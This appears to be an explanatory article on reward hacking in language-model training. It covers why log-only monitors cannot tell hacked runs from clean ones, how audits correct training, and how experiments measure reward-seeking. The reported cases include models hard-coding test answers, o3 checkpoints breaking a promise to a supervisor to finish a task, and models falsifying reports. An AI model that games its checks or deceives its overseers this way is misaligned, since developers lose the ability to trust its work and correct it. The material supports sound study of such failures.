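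Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. If q had risen only to 0.3, correctness would have ended at 0.49, higher than where it started.

Whether q grows depends on how the network's parameters link different kinds of answer. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes that kind of answer more likely fastest. For an idealised form of training that follows the exact reward gradient, Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share grows when

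$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers. For example, correct programs may differ from rejected ones mainly by returning the right results on the tested inputs. A program that hard-codes those results does the same and may be easier to write, so rewarding correct programs could make hard-coding more likely.

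The second term, hack bias, arises because exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers. It is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

In the simplest case, a model can give only one correct answer and one exploit, and has a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q. If the hacked share is 40%, the sum is −0.2 and the share shrinks. At 60%, the sum is 0.2 and the share grows. So exploits spread only if they already outnumber correct answers. A neural network uses the same parameters for many answers, which can change both terms. If the first term were −0.2 and the second still 2q, exploits would spread from any share above 10%.

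The initial hacked share also affected correctness in the paper's simulations of a one-step choice. Correctness rose when the share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

### Why every monitor fails to tell two runs apart

The earlier program, which answers yes only to 2 and 7, passes all four tests for a function that recognises prime numbers. It is an exploit if the designers want a function that recognises primes, but it would be correct if they wanted one that recognises only those two numbers, and the test results would be the same in both cases.

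The proof applies this idea to a whole training run by comparing a clean run, where every accepted answer is correct, with a hacked run, where some accepted answers are wrong. The two runs are otherwise identical, with the same prompts, check, starting network, training algorithm and random draws.

1. Both runs start with the same network, so their logs match at the start.
2. The same network and random draws produce the same answer to the same prompt.
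3. The check gives that answer the same reward in both runs.
4. The same answer and reward produce the same gradient and the same update, so the networks still match.
5. Repeating these steps keeps the logs identical until the end of training.

A monitor that reads only the log must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Averaged over the random draws, its detection rate in hacked runs equals its false-alarm rate in clean ones. A longer log wouldn't help, because the two logs would still match.

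The log may contain all the prompts, answers, rewards, parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything a program can compute from them. That includes policy entropy, KL divergence from the starting model and every statistic of the score distribution. The proof also allows the monitor to send new answers to the check. Of the three passive signatures, only the gap between proxy and true scores falls outside the result, because computing it requires the true score.

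The conditions under which the hacked share grows depend on idealised training, but the detection proof requires only that an answer's true correctness never affects training. The paper concerns language models and pass-or-fail checks, but the five steps would apply equally to a simulated robot with a numerical score.

### Finding and removing the exploits

Knowing that some accepted answers are exploits isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues take any case in which some accepted answers are labelled correct and others wrong, then swap the two labels on every accepted answer. The log stays the same, so a monitor classifies each answer the same way as before. Each classification is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the monitor's error rate on these answers is at least 50% under one of them.

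A developer who knew that exploits were a minority could rule out a complete swap of the labels, but couldn't identify the exploits from that alone. If 10 of 100 accepted answers are wrong and the developer has no other information about correctness, any of the 100 could be one of the 10.

The swap also prevents a developer from reliably reducing exploitation without losing correct answers. Suppose the accepted answers form two groups, and an update changes their shares of the model's output from 30% and 20% to 35% and 15%. The update has worked if the shrinking group consists of exploits, but has made the model worse if it consists of the correct answers. A method that uses only the log would make the same update in both cases.

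This limit applies to the common penalty on KL divergence from a reference policy. If the divergence is K, the share of answers that are exploits can differ from the reference policy's share by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. If training has made the model exploit less often than the reference policy, the penalty can increase exploitation by pulling the model back toward that policy.

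### An earlier result about corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used a similar argument to study how well an agent can act when its observed reward may be wrong. They measured regret, or how much less true reward the agent collects than the best possible policy would. If there is no limit on how the observed reward can be wrong, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

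In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Suppose that this reading is 1 per step, that baking cakes produces a reading of 0, and that the readings are either correct or exactly reversed. A robot that spends 70% of its time in the shower and the rest baking collects an average true reward of 0.7 per step if the readings are correct and 0.3 if they are reversed. Splitting its time equally guarantees 0.5, the most that any split can guarantee.

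The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same. This allows the evaluator to err in both directions, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. But Moya and colleagues show that a monitor still can't tell from the training record whether the evaluator is being exploited, even when the evaluator never rejects a correct answer.

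Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the number of faulty states, those where the observed reward is wrong, is not enough to keep regret low. They construct a case with at most two faulty states and many good ones, where even an agent that accounts for possible errors can have nearly the highest possible regret. With ten states that might be faulty, it can lose 90% of the available reward per step. The agent sees each state's reward only while in that state, so it has no second reading to check an inflated one against.

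The problem becomes solvable when the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. One state known to be reliable is enough. Otherwise, if at most k states give faulty readings, a majority vote among more than 2k states gives the right answer, so five are enough when two may be faulty. The laboratory room in the navigation experiments played a similar role by providing a second score that didn't depend on the simulator's sliding.

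### What the theorem leaves open

The detection theorem covers every way of labelling the accepted answers as correct or wrong. A developer usually knows enough to dismiss most of these labellings. If the prompt asks for a function that recognises primes, a program that recognises only 2 and 7 is wrong, and a person or a language model can see this by reading the prompt and the program. The log includes the prompt, but under the theorem a monitor can't assume that the prompt's wording determines which answers are correct.

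Moya and colleagues therefore leave open that a monitor may work well on a particular task. The obstacle disappears when we know enough to rule out one of the two matching cases. Existing detectors rely on assumptions to do this. TRACE, for example, assumes that exploitation takes less reasoning than honest work, and the test that reformats answers assumes that layout doesn't affect quality.

The theorem is most restrictive for a signature meant to work in every domain, because it can't use knowledge of a particular task. It could still use a general assumption about how exploits differ from good work. But that assumption would have to hold for boats, compilers and medical advice, and a monitor can't confirm it from training logs alone.

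### What audits add

The most direct way to tell the clean run from the hacked one is to audit a random sample of accepted answers, checking whether each is truly correct. If a share q of accepted answers is wrong, n audits have a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of finding at least one wrong answer. A 95% chance takes about 60 audits when q is 5% and about 300 when q is 1%. This calculation is the same in every domain, though the work of auditing varies. Correlation tracking gets the same kind of outside information from human ratings.

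Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. Let g be the gradient of the reward and h the gradient of the share of answers that are exploits, which the audits make it possible to estimate. Their correction removes the part of h that lies along g and moves the parameters against the rest:

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

The correction is perpendicular to g, so it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit, so the correction increases correct answers by as much as it reduces exploits. For example, if g is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), ordinary training increases exploits at a rate of 0.6, and a correction of strength λ reduces them at a rate of 0.64λ. Exploits become rarer only if λ is above about 0.94.

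The researchers tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could exploit the check by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the check would reject, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

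| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, so nearly every accepted answer was an exploit.

The test favoured audits because exploits were common from the start and all took a similar form, and a program could audit each answer perfectly. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would be far too expensive if people had to do it. Auditing fewer makes the estimate of h less reliable, because each audited exploit stands in for more unaudited ones. An exploit counts four times at an audit rate of one in four, but would count a hundred times at one in a hundred, so a few chance discoveries could dominate the estimate.

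### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. An experimenter can create a situation where following the grader and following the developers' intentions lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

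The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in Python code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Each description of a preference becomes about 4,600 documents, none of which shows a model acting on it. Both copies then write code, and the measure of reward-seeking is

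$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers double, users single}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers single, users double}),$$

where each rate is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks. If the rates are 90% and 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. (For most comparisons, the researchers use the log-odds of the rates so that the gap doesn't shrink when both rates are close to 0% or 100%.)

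The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences because a model may otherwise infer that one party shares the other's preference. In early trials, where the documents described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents attributed to EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. The researchers avoid putting the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might recognise that it is being tested.

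To check the method, three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements identified the right target in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way.

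They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The gap grew clearly on short Python problems, but results on longer agentic tasks were mixed.

In another experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its assignment only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

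| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Judged by the 9% alone, the late checkpoint would look more honest than the early one. But the late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what the documents had taught it about the grader, which an ordinary honesty test would not have shown. A second test, about falsifying reports, produced the same pattern.

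The method also measured larger gaps for models trained to exploit their tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained as an exploiter. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 2 and 15 points. The Kimi exploiter still had a smaller gap than the original gpt-oss-120b, so no single threshold would classify all four models correctly. A developer would need an earlier version of the same model for comparison.

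The trend may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but could not.

A small gap also doesn't rule out exploitation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to follow the grader. The boat in CoastRunners exploited its score but had no beliefs about graders that an experimenter could change. The method measures a tendency in models that can learn from documents, but can't show whether a particular answer is an exploit.

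### Why a general habit might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that variety in training is one such pressure, and that enough of it can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start.

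Training on many kinds of task could favor a general exploit over narrow ones. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can gain from 100 updates, while a habit of working out what the grader checks could gain from all 10,000. With only two kinds of task, each narrow trick could gain from 5,000 updates, so the general habit would have much less of an advantage. The same reasoning applies to honest skills such as arithmetic, so a strategy that spreads across tasks isn't necessarily an exploit.

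The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a behaviour's growth in each batch is proportional to its frequency multiplied by its average reward advantage, which is how much better it scores than the alternatives. A behaviour in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 1.5 would gain as much as one in 30% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. In the report, this product predicted changes during reinforcement learning better than initial frequency alone. The prediction works for both good and bad behaviour because the evaluator's reward is the only score in the formula.

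Models also differ in how readily they carry exploitation from one task to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the checks in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

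The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, so they differed in how often they used that ability unprompted. If a developer plants a flaw and a model like GPT-OSS exploits it, the model may well exploit flaws that nobody has found. The same result from a model like Qwen 3 would be much weaker evidence about other flaws. However, EleutherAI compared the models after fine-tuning them on examples. Its attempts to produce the habit in Qwen 3 through reinforcement learning mostly failed unless the prompt asked for exploits, and some of the apparent exploits in those runs were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the weaker tests had missed.
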